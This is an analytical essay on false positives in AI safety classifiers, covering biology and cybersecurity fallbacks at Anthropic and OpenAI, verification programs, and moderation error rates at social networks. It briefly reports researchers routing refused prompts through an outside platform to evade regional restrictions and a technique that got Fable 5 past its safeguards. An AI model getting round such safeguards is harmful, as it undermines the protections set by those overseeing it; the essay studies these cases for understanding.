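On August 7, 2026, Anthropic replaced the classifier. It rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. As mentioned earlier, biology fallbacks fell by 85%, and the company said health professionals could now get more help with clinical work.

Anthropic has described the 85% reduction in two ways. The August post applies it to biology-related fallbacks in general, while *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's announcement of the next version, applies it to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The difference matters to researchers. If the old classifier caused 1,000 fallbacks, half on research and half on elementary or medical questions, cutting only the elementary and medical ones by 85% would leave 75 of those and all 500 on research,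 an overall fall of about 43%. If fallbacks fell by 85% overall while the classifier kept blocking research, then research caused at most about 15% of them at launch.

The announcement doesn't give a miss rate for the new classifier. Anthropic says it checked that the classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, which could describe a recall of 99% or 85%. A developer can cut any classifier's fallbacks by 85% by raising the threshold far enough. Anthropic attributes the improvement to a better classifier, and the detailed rewriting makes that plausible, but only recall figures from before and after the change could show how much it reduced protection. Anthropic did publish such a figure for the 2025 system, which together with Claude refused more than 95% of a large set of artificial attacks.

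The research that the new classifier still sent to Opus 5 can be valuable. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes using the company's Mythos and Opus models for tasks from the early stages of drug development, and notes that the company's most capable model blocked life science research at the time. Mythos models are versions of the same models with fewer restrictions. In a later project, nearly half of the proteins that Mythos 5.1 designed attached to their targets, compared with the usual 10–15%. A fallback could therefore add months of laboratory work for a researcher designing drugs, so not every fallback is a minor inconvenience.

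Fable 5.1 kept the August biology rules and continued to send life science research to Opus models. Fable 5.2's safeguards also intervene. Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on a benchmark of scientific research tasks, against 75.3% for Mythos 5.2, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes such gaps to the safeguards. The difference is small, but it is an average over many tasks, and the safeguards probably did not intervene in most of them.

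The same page suggests that the restrictions will spread to ordinary models. Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 82.6% on a protein design test, compared with 79.1% for Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had reserved for vetted users. Anthropic already runs biology classifiers on Opus 5.5, the model in the novelist's example. As cheaper models become more capable, more amateurs are likely to encounter classifiers designed for the most powerful models.

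### Access for vetted scientists

Anthropic developed the Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government to serve professional researchers. Vetted participants can use certain Claude models, including Mythos, with biology safeguards designed for professional research, while all other safeguards remain in place. When Fable 5.1 came out, the program had enrolled its first participants, and only some US organizations could use Mythos 5.1. Researchers can now apply for access to Mythos 5.2. By default, Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days to monitor safety.

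OpenAI has a similar program for institutions with which it has service agreements, and considers their biosafety and security controls before granting access. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

Verifying people's identities gives a company evidence that the wording of a request can't provide, but it can make those who remain unverified look more suspicious. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 people ask Claude about dual-use toxicology and five of them, or 1 in 2,000, are planning harm. If 8,000 professionals join the verification program and none of the five does, the rate among everyone else rises to 1 in 400. A flag on an unverified user is then about five times as likely to be correct, even though the amateur toxicologists haven't changed. The company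 also has fewer paying customers to lose by keeping the block strict.

Some amateurs might still qualify, since Anthropic sometimes mentions vetted individuals as well as organizations, but its descriptions consistently refer to professionals or researchers.

### Flags that nobody can confirm

Some flags remain uncertain even after a company investigates them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers activity the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, including suspected biological misuse. In one case, a researcher asked Claude to help write a grant application for a project that would alter chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain, to study how it spreads and evades the immune system. Anthropic blocked the request. Ortutay reports that the company accepted that such research could "certainly" lead to better vaccines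 and treatments, but said it could also make the virus more dangerous.

Other cases involved bird flu, venoms and toxins, and the family of viruses that includes smallpox. According to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, Anthropic later discovered that the researchers had used an outside platform to get around its regional restrictions. When Claude rejected a prompt, the platform automatically sent it to another AI model.

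Anthropic shut down the accounts without knowing what the researchers intended. The company acted on the combination of sensitive research and attempts to hide it, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, which draws on reporting by The New York Times. Some of the requests came through a platform used by many life scientists, including virologists with ties to civilian and military institutions.

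Concealment is better evidence of misuse than topic, but it also has innocent explanations. A scientist in a country that Anthropic doesn't serve has to hide their location to use Claude. Someone whose legitimate questions keep triggering a classifier may word them vaguely or try another model. Strict safeguards can therefore encourage the behavior that companies later treat as suspicious.

Suppose 1 in 1,000 scientists who ask for help with this kind of research is working on a weapon, and concealment is 20 times as common among them as among the others. About 2% of the scientists who conceal something would then be working on a weapon. Anthropic could be right to close all of their accounts, even if 98% of them were harmless, because a missed weapons program could do so much harm.

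Anthropic might never learn what percentage of its flags are false positives. A vaccine researcher and a weapon-maker could submit the same grant application, so the text alone doesn't establish intent. Once Anthropic closes an account, it can no longer see what the person does next. If a researcher finishes the application with another model and develops a vaccine ten years later, nobody is likely to mark the original flag as a false positive. Anthropic shares information with the authorities where it considers this appropriate, and a police or intelligence investigation might establish intent in a few cases. But a failure to find a weapons program wouldn't prove that the person was harmless.

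Anthropic can confirm only that someone evaded its regional restrictions. That may be enough reason to close an account, but it doesn't make the biology classifier's flag correct. A company that counted every such account as confirmed misuse would overstate the classifier's precision. If it then used those cases as training examples, the next classifier would learn to treat chikungunya research itself as misuse.

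John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that companies must make such judgments for society "without any kind of democratic or deliberative oversight". An outside panel with access to the evidence could at least check whether Anthropic's reasons for closing an account were sound, although it would often be as unsure as Anthropic about what the researcher had planned.

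## Cybersecurity classifiers on deployed AI assistants

A security professional can often prove a harmless purpose more easily than a vaccine researcher can. Companies hire penetration testers to break into their systems and report the weak points, usually under a contract that lists the systems and the dates. But the classifier's only input is the conversation with the assistant, which doesn't include the contract.

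The part of a security test that the classifier can see looks like a crime. A tester and a criminal both find a way into the network, take over an ordinary account, give it administrator powers, and then move on to other machines. Anthropic counts these steps as part of security professionals' daily work, and says the difference is who takes them and under what authorization. Pasting the contract into the conversation proves little, because a criminal can write one too. In the student competition described earlier, models refused prompts that mentioned authorization more often than those that didn't.

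Simpler requests can be just as ambiguous. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of asking a model to find vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could use) in "my code". The user may want to fix them, or may want to attack everyone who runs the same program.

A false flag in this field can also cause the kind of harm the classifier is meant to prevent, because a blocked defender may leave a security hole open. In an earlier example, an answer from a weaker model counted as 1 unit of harm and a missed case of misuse as 10,000, so using the weaker model was justified whenever the chance of misuse was above about 0.01%. Suppose 1 in 500 blocked defensive requests leaves a hole that a criminal later uses, doing as much harm as a missed case. The average false flag then does 21 units of harm, and the chance of misuse has to be above about 0.2% to justify a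 flag. If the weaker model finds the hole anyway, there is no extra harm.

Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic’s powerful Fable model* reports that cybersecurity experts said a government order that took Fable 5 offline in June 2026 could backfire, because the same tools help both defenders and attackers.

### Anthropic's four categories

In summer 2026 Anthropic published a description of what Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers were meant to block. It sorts requests into four categories:

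| Category | Example | What Fable 5 was meant to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Developing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual-use | Penetration testing | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to trustworthy users |
| Low-risk dual-use | Scanning publicly accessible systems | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging | Allow, apart from accidental blocks |

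Even the prohibited category includes some legitimate work. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of the listed techniques, such as evading antivirus software, to test whether their own defenses would detect them. It prohibits these techniques anyway because they could do a lot of harm and are common in real attacks.

The high-risk category covers much of what independent researchers do, including bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders to find and report flaws. When the classifier blocks a bug bounty hunter, Anthropic can count the block as a correct detection, although it is a false positive under the harm-based definition.

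The risk category of a vulnerability search depends on the flaw. Fixing a simple or known flaw is benign, finding one that other models or tools could find is low-risk, and finding one that other widely available models would miss is high-risk. A request to check a program for flaws could belong to any of these categories, and no one can tell which until the program has been checked. A classifier that also reads the model's answer has more information, but it still has to determine whether another widely available model would have found the same flaw.

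The boundary also moves as other models improve. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021. A model that could find the flaw before then would have given attackers a large advantage, but it would give them none today because every scanner detects it.

The list of benign uses is broad and includes security education, questions about historical vulnerabilities, and taking malware apart to see how it works. Modifying video games is outside the classifiers' scope. The list describes what Anthropic intended, but the classifiers don't always match it. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), a help page, warns that safety classifiers may interrupt malware analysis on the company's generally available models.

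### The update of June 30, 2026

The government order restricted access to Fable 5 by foreign nationals. It followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around the model's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone on June 12. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. According to the post, the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but the post gives no figure for the increase.

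The 99% figure is the classifier's recall on one technique, and its recall on misuse in general may be very different. Anthropic says that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work and that several weaker models, including Opus 4.8, could find the same vulnerabilities. The company therefore accepted more false alarms for programmers in order to block something it considered unlikely to be dangerous.

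One reason for a wide safety margin was that someone who got slightly past the classifier would reach only requests that were probably harmless. Another was that the suspension had kept everyone from using the model for nearly three weeks. Anthropic says it worked closely with the government on the new classifier, but does not say whether the restrictions would have stayed in place without that classifier. If they would have, the extra false alarms were a minor drawback for most users compared with losing access to the model.

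A small increase in the false-positive rate per request can still be noticeable to programmers, because one coding session can involve dozens of requests. For example, if a session has 50 requests and errors are independent, raising the rate from 0.1% to 0.3% increases the share of harmless sessions with at least one false flag from about 5% to 14%.

### Complaints from security workers

Security workers complained about Fable 5 soon after its launch. SecurityBrief US quotes one who found in tests that terms central to routine defensive work, such as "impact analysis" and "CVEs" (catalog entries for publicly known vulnerabilities), often triggered the fallback to Opus 4.8. This person said that Anthropic had reported a false-positive rate of roughly 5%, and that the rate in the tests was significantly higher.

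However, Anthropic's figure was an alert rate, which counts every fallback, including the justified ones (The Hacker News, 2026). As with the biology questions, the rate in security work could also be much higher than the low average over all sessions.

The complaint is good evidence that ordinary defensive vocabulary could trigger the classifier. It doesn't show how often this happened to security workers in general, because the quoted remarks don't include how many prompts the testers tried or how they chose them.

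Evidence on missed attacks looked much better for Anthropic. The Hacker News reports that an outside partner tried harmful requests in single messages, together with 30 publicly known ways of getting around safeguards, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. This is a strong result for single messages, but a classifier that blocked almost everything about security would also pass, so the test can't show how well the classifier separates attackers from defenders.

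### Fewer blocks on newer models

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 at the start of September and reported 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity in one passage and around 60% fewer interventions per session for Claude Code users in another. The second figure includes justified blocks, so the two would match only if false positives and justified blocks fell by about the same proportion.

Part of the reduction came from a change in the rules. Fable 5.1 is now allowed to look for vulnerabilities, but not to write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of them. Suppose the old safeguards intervened 1,000 times, 400 of them on searches for vulnerabilities. Allowing those searches removes 400 interventions, so the classifier needs to remove only 200 of the other 600 to reach a 60% reduction. Users benefit either way, but the classifier itself improved less than the overall reduction suggests.

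Anthropic compares Fable 5.1 with the previous safeguards on Fable 5, presumably the stricter classifier from June 30. If that classifier had doubled the number of interventions, a 60% cut would leave them only 20% below their level at launch.

An outside test, with tasks Anthropic hadn't chosen, supports the direction of the change. In *GlobeBench*, the benchmark of simulated environments described earlier, Fable 5.1 refused about half as many items as Fable 5.

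The company also had commercial reasons to act. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests to different AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions.

Fable 5.2 followed in November. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's early testing, Fable 5.2 produced about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks than Fable 5.1, 40% fewer biology blocks and 55% fewer blocks overall. If the total covers only those two subjects, the percentages imply that cybersecurity accounted for about three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks.

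Two successive cuts of 60% would leave roughly 16% of the original blocks, but this is only a rough estimate because the first figure is for interventions per session in Claude Code and the second is for blocks in three products. The number of blocks can also fall because people change what they ask. If penetration testers move to a less restricted model or give up on Fable, they stop adding to the total even if the classifier would treat them as before.

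Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's, but confirming this would require recall figures from before and after the change, as with the August biology update.

The cuts don't help everyone equally, because Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing and exploit writing. In October, between the two releases, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) said that the safeguards on its generally available models "block most cyber work". A web developer could see most false flags disappear while a hobbyist who writes exploits for old, abandoned software sees no change.

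### OpenAI's rerouting

OpenAI had introduced a similar fallback in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. It was the first model the company treated as having high cybersecurity capability under its safety framework. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that classifiers check for signs of suspicious activity and send high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which is less capable in cybersecurity.

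At first, many users got no notice of the switch. In *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the Hacker News forum, a paying user reported that the model suddenly became slower and felt different on February 12. The user turned on detailed logs and found that GPT-5.2 was answering. At the time, only a test version of OpenAI's command-line tool showed a message about rerouting, and the company planned to add one to its other products.

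A bug apparently also wrongly flagged some users, and OpenAI seems to have fixed it soon afterward. Such errors have little to do with base rates or the wording of requests, so the complaints from February are a poor guide to how the classifier behaves when it works as designed.

Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, counts dozens of false-positive reports on the tool's public GitHub page. These reports give developers specific cases to investigate. But like the appeals discussed earlier, they can't provide a false-positive rate, and some of the people who complained may have been rerouted correctly.

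OpenAI said only that it expected the measures to affect "a very small portion of traffic". Even an exact percentage would not show how the effects are distributed among users. Suppose a million users each send 1,000 requests a month, and the system reroutes 0.1% of all requests, or one million, to a weaker model. If the errors were spread evenly, each user would get one weaker answer that month, but if the system rerouted whole accounts, 1,000 people would lose the better model for the entire month.

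The second possibility was realistic, because OpenAI's early checks often applied to accounts. According to Vaughan, repeated flags can cause all of a user's requests to be rerouted until the user is verified or the restriction ends. OpenAI said it planned to switch to checking individual requests in most cases, because verification might not suit everyone.

Checking individual requests is much less disruptive than account-level measures for a programmer whose work occasionally looks suspicious, but it may be worse at stopping attackers who split a job into steps that each look innocent. This is probably why OpenAI has kept some account-level measures for GPT-6 Astra, although it accepts that its automated systems may flag valuable defensive work.

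### How verification changes the odds

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program let people prove who they are in exchange for fewer restrictions. Verification can change the probability of misuse before a request is read, but it does not make the classifier better at interpreting the request.

Suppose 100,000 people ask an assistant for help with exploits, and 100 of them, or 1 in 1,000, are planning a crime. Verification accepts 40,000 honest users and two criminals. Suppose also that a flag multiplies the odds of misuse by 190, as in the earlier example:

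| Group | Planning a crime | Chance after a flag |
|---|---:|---:|
| Everyone, without verification | 1 in 1,000 | 16% |
| Verified users | about 1 in 20,000 | 0.9% |
| Unverified users | about 1 in 610 | 24% |

The company can reasonably ignore many flags on verified users that it would act on if they were on other users. Honest users who don't get verified look slightly more suspicious than before, for the same reason as the amateur toxicologists in the previous section.

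All of this depends on how well the program keeps criminals out. If 20 of them get through instead of two, misuse among verified users falls only by half, to 1 in 2,000. A criminal who steals a verified account also benefits from its owner's good record. That may be why, from December 15, 2026, even the lowest tier of Anthropic's program requires applicants to use phishing-resistant login methods and no longer allows long-lived access keys.

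A qualified tester whose identity is known can still attack a system without permission, so for its higher tiers, Anthropic asks some applicants to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It also keeps participants' data by default to monitor for misuse, which people may be less likely to attempt when the company knows their names.

### Who can get verified

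Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), in its December version, describes three tiers:

| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Organizations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Organizations | Two weeks, currently longer because of high demand |
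| Specialized Access | Testing power grids or interbank transfer systems | Organizations | None |

Defense Access is open to bug bounty hunters, individual researchers and volunteers who maintain open-source software. They need a paid plan, a government photo ID and a description of their security work, and they may have to take a live selfie. But an individual can't get Red Team Access, however skilled or well known. An independent researcher can therefore use the program to confirm a flaw, but may be blocked when developing an exploit for it.

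Starting a company might help someone who tests security at weekends get Red Team Access. A testing firm can qualify with a recent credit for discovering a vulnerability, if the credit is in the firm's name. A small firm without such proof needs at least two testers with professional certificates, a business registration at least a year old and evidence of recent work. These requirements are reasonable for a business but almost impossible for a weekend tester to meet.

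It is less clear whether students and hobbyists qualify for Defense Access, because Anthropic neither excludes them nor lists them among its intended users. A beginner may have no security work to describe yet. A university can apply as an organization, which could help students whose department takes part, but not people teaching themselves at home. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, judged from early cases that Anthropic seemed to look for public work tied to a specific organization, such as published vulnerabilities or conference talks.

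OpenAI's first level looks easier to reach because individual users can verify their identity online. OpenAI offered its more permissive models only by invitation when the program began. It said it wanted very few users to need the program at all. That would be better for hobbyists, who would keep access without having to prove anything.

The companies have plausible reasons for being stricter with offensive work. In the October version of its page, Anthropic says it considers whether it can confirm an organization's identity, whether someone could divert the model's abilities to other uses, and whether a government could compel access. It is also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Unlike a company, an individual working alone usually has no records that Anthropic can check and no colleagues who might notice misuse.

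The exclusion still harms security. Bug bounties exist because outsiders find flaws that a company's own staff miss, and some hobbyists later become professionals. Allowing individuals a narrow range of offensive uses, such as attacking systems set up for training, might recover some of that benefit at little risk. It would be difficult, though, to make sure that the target was a training system.

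Neither company's description of its program gives the number of applicants or the share accepted. Anthropic's published waiting times are targets, and they have changed. An earlier help page, *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, gave a target of two business days, and the October version gave seven. AppSec Santa reports only one actual waiting time, about three hours, for a researcher whom Claude had blocked that morning. One quick approval doesn't show how long most people wait, and someone who received no answer would have had less reason to tell a newsletter.

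Anthropic also said on its earlier page that it expected to reject some eligible applicants by mistake, and that approved users might still have legitimate work blocked. Rejected applicants can now reapply after seven days.

An acceptance rate would help, but it could make the program look more open than it is. Suppose the classifier regularly blocks 1,000 hobbyists, and only 100 of them apply because the rest assume they need an employer. If Anthropic accepts 90, its acceptance rate is 90%, but 910 of the 1,000 blocked hobbyists still have no verified access.

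## Evidence from content moderation

Social networks publish much more about their mistakes than AI companies do, partly because EU law requires it. Some publish their own estimates of precision, which AI companies seldom do.

In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that it had been removing too much content. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company removed millions of pieces of content a day in December 2024, and one or two out of every ten removals may have been mistakes. The estimate excludes action against large-scale spam. Meta decided to focus its automated searches on illegal and severe violations, such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud, and to rely more on user reports before acting on milder ones. By August, Meta reported in *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) that mistakes in the US had fallen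 by more than 75%.

A company can halve its wrongful removals by removing half as much content. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that Meta took down 3.4 million pieces of hateful content in the first quarter of 2025, compared with 7.4 million a year earlier. If 15% of these removals were wrong in both years, mistakes fell from about 1.1 million to 0.5 million without any improvement in precision. The trade site Social Media Today objected that more harmful content would get through. Meta points to its figures for prevalence, measured as a share of what people view, which have stayed level in most problem areas.

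Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) later put its precision at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, and its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put them at about 91% and 92% for the first half of 2026. These figures are far above the 1.9% in the earlier example of an AI assistant, mainly because people break a social network's rules far more often than they ask an AI assistant for help with a weapon. Meta removed less than 1% of all content in the third quarter of 2025 and removed less than 0.1% by mistake.

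A rate below 0.1% can still mean many posts. Meta counts hundreds of billions of pieces of content from its users each quarter, and 0.1% of 100 billion is 100 million.

Meta's staff label samples of removed content to estimate precision. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that two people may check the same item, and a third settles any disagreement. They apply Meta's own rules, so if a rule is too broad, the harmless posts it bans count as correct removals. Meta reports one average for each platform, which covers most of its enforcement. It doesn't break the average down by topic, so people outside Meta couldn't tell if precision for posts about antique rifles were only 50%.

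### What European platforms report

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, platforms must file a record of each moderation decision in a public database and publish summary reports. For *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) collected 630 million of these records from eight platforms for the second half of 2025, along with the platforms' figures for how well their automated moderation works.

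Those figures can be checked against each other. A classifier's errors are the violations it misses plus the harmless items it flags, so accuracy, precision and recall together determine what share of the tested items broke the rules:

share of violations = (1 − accuracy) / ((1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) / precision)

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations |
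|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | under 1% |
| YouTube (users' content) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1.1% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible |

YouTube's accuracy of nearly 99% is weak evidence of performance, since a system that never flagged anything would score about the same. TikTok's high precision may be weak evidence too, because if 96% of the items it tested were violations, flagging every item would have given a precision of 96%. Snapchat's three figures can't describe the same set of items, because with that precision and recall its accuracy would have to be at least about 88%, even allowing for rounding. Other platforms may also have combined figures from different sets, in which case the last column is wrong for them as well. Either way, ranking the platforms by precision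 would be a mistake.

It is also hard to tell how many decisions were automated. TikTok labeled 91% of its records as fully automated. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automation in their summaries but labeled none of their 237 million records as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its decisions as made without automation, yet it made practically all of them on the day the content appeared, a combination Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible.

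### Why reversed appeals don't give an error rate

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users had appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms themselves, which reversed 30% of them. In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard uses the platforms' reports to calculate a reversal rate of 39.1% for the second half of 2025 alone. TikTok reversed 46.2% of the complaints it decided, and YouTube reversed 9.6%.

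It's tempting to conclude that platforms get 30% or 40% of their decisions wrong, or that TikTok makes five times as many mistakes as YouTube. But a reversal rate describes only the decisions that people appealed. Here are two invented platforms, each with about 10 million harmless posts:

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Posts removed | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrongly removed | 1,000 | 200 |
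| Wrong removals appealed | 200 | 200 |
| Correct removals appealed | 300 | 300 |
| Appeals reversed | 200 | 200 |
| **Reversal rate** | **40%** | **40%** |
| Precision | 90% | 98% |
| False-positive rate | 0.01% | 0.002% |

Platform A makes five times as many mistakes as platform B, but most of its wronged users don't appeal, so the two platforms have the same reversal rate. On both, the reversal rate is thousands of times the false-positive rate.

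Appeals can still establish a minimum error rate for removals. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper by three Meta employees, treats each reversal as the platform's admission of a mistake. On that assumption, if a platform removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 of those removals, at least 4.7% were wrong, however many people never appealed. Some reversals may be goodwill or rest on new evidence, so the paper allows for some share not to count as admissions. A platform that had promised an error rate of at most 3% would have broken its promise unless more than 36% of the 47,000 reversals were made for such reasons.

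TikTok's figures need careful handling. It reversed about 7.1 million decisions in the half-year. Its summary report lists 259 million moderation actions taken on its own initiative, which would give a minimum error rate of 2.8%, but the public database contains only 169 million, which would give 4.2%. TikTok's reported precision implies an error rate of 2.4%. The reversals may include decisions from before July, complaints about posts that TikTok left up, and decisions that people made. Such mismatches are a more likely explanation for the gap than misreported precision. Agarwal and colleagues recommend ruling them out before drawing any conclusion about quality.

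They also warn that the law doesn't define "accuracy". A platform could define it as the share of decisions that nobody successfully appealed, and then improve it by rejecting more appeals or discouraging people from filing them. Maynard counts about 1.5 million suspensions at YouTube for complaints the platform considered manifestly unfounded. Most of those complaints may well have been unfounded, but someone whose harmless hobby video YouTube has removed twice might hesitate to complain a third time.

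People who lose an appeal can go to an outside body. Maynard finds that these bodies decided 85.5% of cases against the platforms. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) suggests that default decisions explain this high rate. The centre made about 10,300 decisions in the year to March 2026, and 72% of them went to the user by default because the platform never sent the content. Including these defaults, platforms lost 88% of cases. When the centre's staff could see what the platform had removed, they disagreed with it 52% of the time.

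The staff disagreed most often about posts removed under rules on restricted goods, in 65 of 100 cases. At Meta, this category includes drugs and firearms. The result would fit with classifiers confusing legal collecting with illegal sales, but the report doesn't describe the posts. The sample also isn't random, since it includes only people who cared enough to go to an outside body.

### Scanning for child sexual abuse material

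A false flag does more harm when it can lead to a police investigation. Google, Meta, Microsoft and others voluntarily scan emails, private messages and photos for child sexual abuse material. They mostly use hash matching, which compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. Google and Yubo, a social app popular with teenagers, also use classifiers to find new material, and Yubo tries to detect adults soliciting children. The companies send reports to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes them to police in the countries concerned.

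The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) lists the companies' error ratios for 2024, each calculated differently:

| Company | Error ratio | What it counts |
|---|---:|---|
| Google | 0.54% (10 of 1,834) | Hash matches that human reviewers rejected |
| Meta | 0.12% (1,800 of 1.5 million) | Items restored and account actions reversed |
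| Yubo | 13% | Cases flagged as grooming in which moderators took no action |

Google's ratio is the share of flags that its reviewers rejected, so the precision of its hash matching was about 99.5%. Meta's ratio includes only mistakes that Meta later corrected, so its true error rate is at least that high. Users appealed about 76,900 of Meta's actions and won about 2% of those appeals.

Hash matching avoids the base-rate problem because its false-positive rate is very low. Microsoft processed 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024 and identified about 26,000 as abuse material, or 1 in 370,000. If 0.54% of those were false matches, as at Google, the false-positive rate was about 1 in 70 million. A classifier with a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 would have flagged 9.6 million harmless items in the same year. But hash matching finds only copies of images that someone has already identified.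 Finding new abuse requires a classifier, and Yubo's error ratio is much closer to what one would expect from a classifier.

Police see a different kind of error, in reports that turn out not to be criminally relevant. Germany's federal criminal police office, the BKA (2025), received 205,728 reports from NCMEC in 2024 and found 106,353 of them (52%) criminally relevant under German law. The BKA gives a total of 180,287 reports for 2023, of which 89,336 (just under 50%) were relevant, according to a paper from the German parliament (Bundestag, 2025).

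Opponents of scanning sometimes treat the other half as false alarms by the software, but these figures don't establish that. Several things can make a report irrelevant:

- The software may have matched or classified the wrong image, which is a technical error.
- The software may have recognized a naked child correctly, in a picture that is lawful in Germany, such as a family's beach photo.
- The material may break a company's rules or US law but not German law.

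The BKA's totals don't separate these. They also include reports about public posts, which NCMEC accepts along with reports from scans of private messages. The 52% is the precision of the whole reporting system, judged by German criminal law, so it can be low even when hash matching makes almost no mistakes.

The argument for scanning rests on the harm done by child sexual abuse and on the children scanning helps to find. German police recorded 17,126 cases of such abuse in 2025, according to *Zahlen und Fakten* (2026), a fact sheet from UBSKM, the government's commissioner on the subject. The Bundestag paper attributes a considerable share of solved cases to NCMEC reports. Agence Europe's *In derogation of ‘e-Privacy’ directive, a European Commission report demonstrates effectiveness* describes an earlier Commission report that credited voluntary detection with helping to identify thousands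 of children in the EU.

With roughly one irrelevant report for each relevant one, forwarding them all does more good than harm unless an irrelevant report is about as bad as a missed crime. An irrelevant report is usually much less bad, because BKA staff screen the reports before local police get involved. The harm of missing a relevant report varies, because some relevant reports are about teenagers who share a picture without realizing it's illegal.

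Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against scanning, points out in *Chat control evaluation report* that the Commission itself called the available data insufficient to judge whether the scanning is proportionate, and couldn't link the scanning to convictions. These are fair objections to the evidence, but they don't show that scanning fails to protect children. Getting a child out of danger is a useful result even without a conviction.

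### The father and the medical photos

In February 2021, a father in San Francisco noticed that his toddler's penis was swollen. A nurse asked the parents to send photos for a doctor to look at before a video appointment. The doctor prescribed antibiotics, and the boy recovered. Two days after the father took the photos, Google disabled his account, citing "harmful content". Kashmir Hill reported the case in The New York Times in 2022, identifying the father only as Mark.

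A classifier had flagged the photos in the automatic backup from Mark's phone, and Google reported him. The photos were new, so they couldn't have matched the fingerprint of a known image. The San Francisco police obtained everything in his account, including his messages, searches and photos, and concluded that no crime had occurred. The investigator couldn't reach him to say so, because his email address and phone number had been with Google. Mark appealed again using the police report, but Google stood by its decision and deleted the account.

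Hill found a second father, in Texas, who had photographed his son for a doctor in the same month, had lost his account in the same way, and was also cleared by the police.

The photos did show a child's genitals, so the classifier wasn't exactly wrong about their content. Only the reason for taking them made them harmless. A person at Google would also have looked at the photos before the company reported them. If Google measured this classifier as it measures its hash matching, by whether human reviewers confirm the flag, both cases would count as correct detections. Hill also found that NCMEC had included both boys in its count of more than 4,260 potential new child victims that year. Totals of children identified therefore include some false positives too, though two cases can't show how many.

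### Birds, Pokémon and a garden tool

In June 2025 Facebook suspended many groups within a few days. Sarah Perez reported for TechCrunch that they included groups about bird photography, Pokémon, mechanical keyboards, parenting, pets and interior design. Some had hundreds of thousands of members. Facebook cited nudity when it suspended the bird photographers and "dangerous organizations", a category for terrorists and organized crime, when it suspended a Pokémon group. Meta blamed a technical error, which it said it was fixing. Some administrators advised others to wait for Meta to restore the groups rather than appeal.

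The suspensions are weak evidence that classifiers disproportionately flag hobbyists. Pokémon isn't a rare interest, and discussions of keyboards don't resemble terrorist content. If similar words had caused the suspensions, we would expect groups about knives or chemistry to stand out. Meta's explanation fits the pattern better, although the company didn't say what the error was. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), another bug more than doubled the number of false positives for a very brief period at the end of 2025.

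A gardening group in western New York is a much better example of a benign niche interest. In 2021 the Associated Press reported that Facebook kept flagging members' comments about the push-pull hoe, a popular tool, apparently because "hoe" is also an insult. Facebook's notices cited harassment and bullying. The group had more than 7,500 members, and its moderator, Elizabeth Licata, had trouble finding anyone at Facebook to whom she could explain the term.

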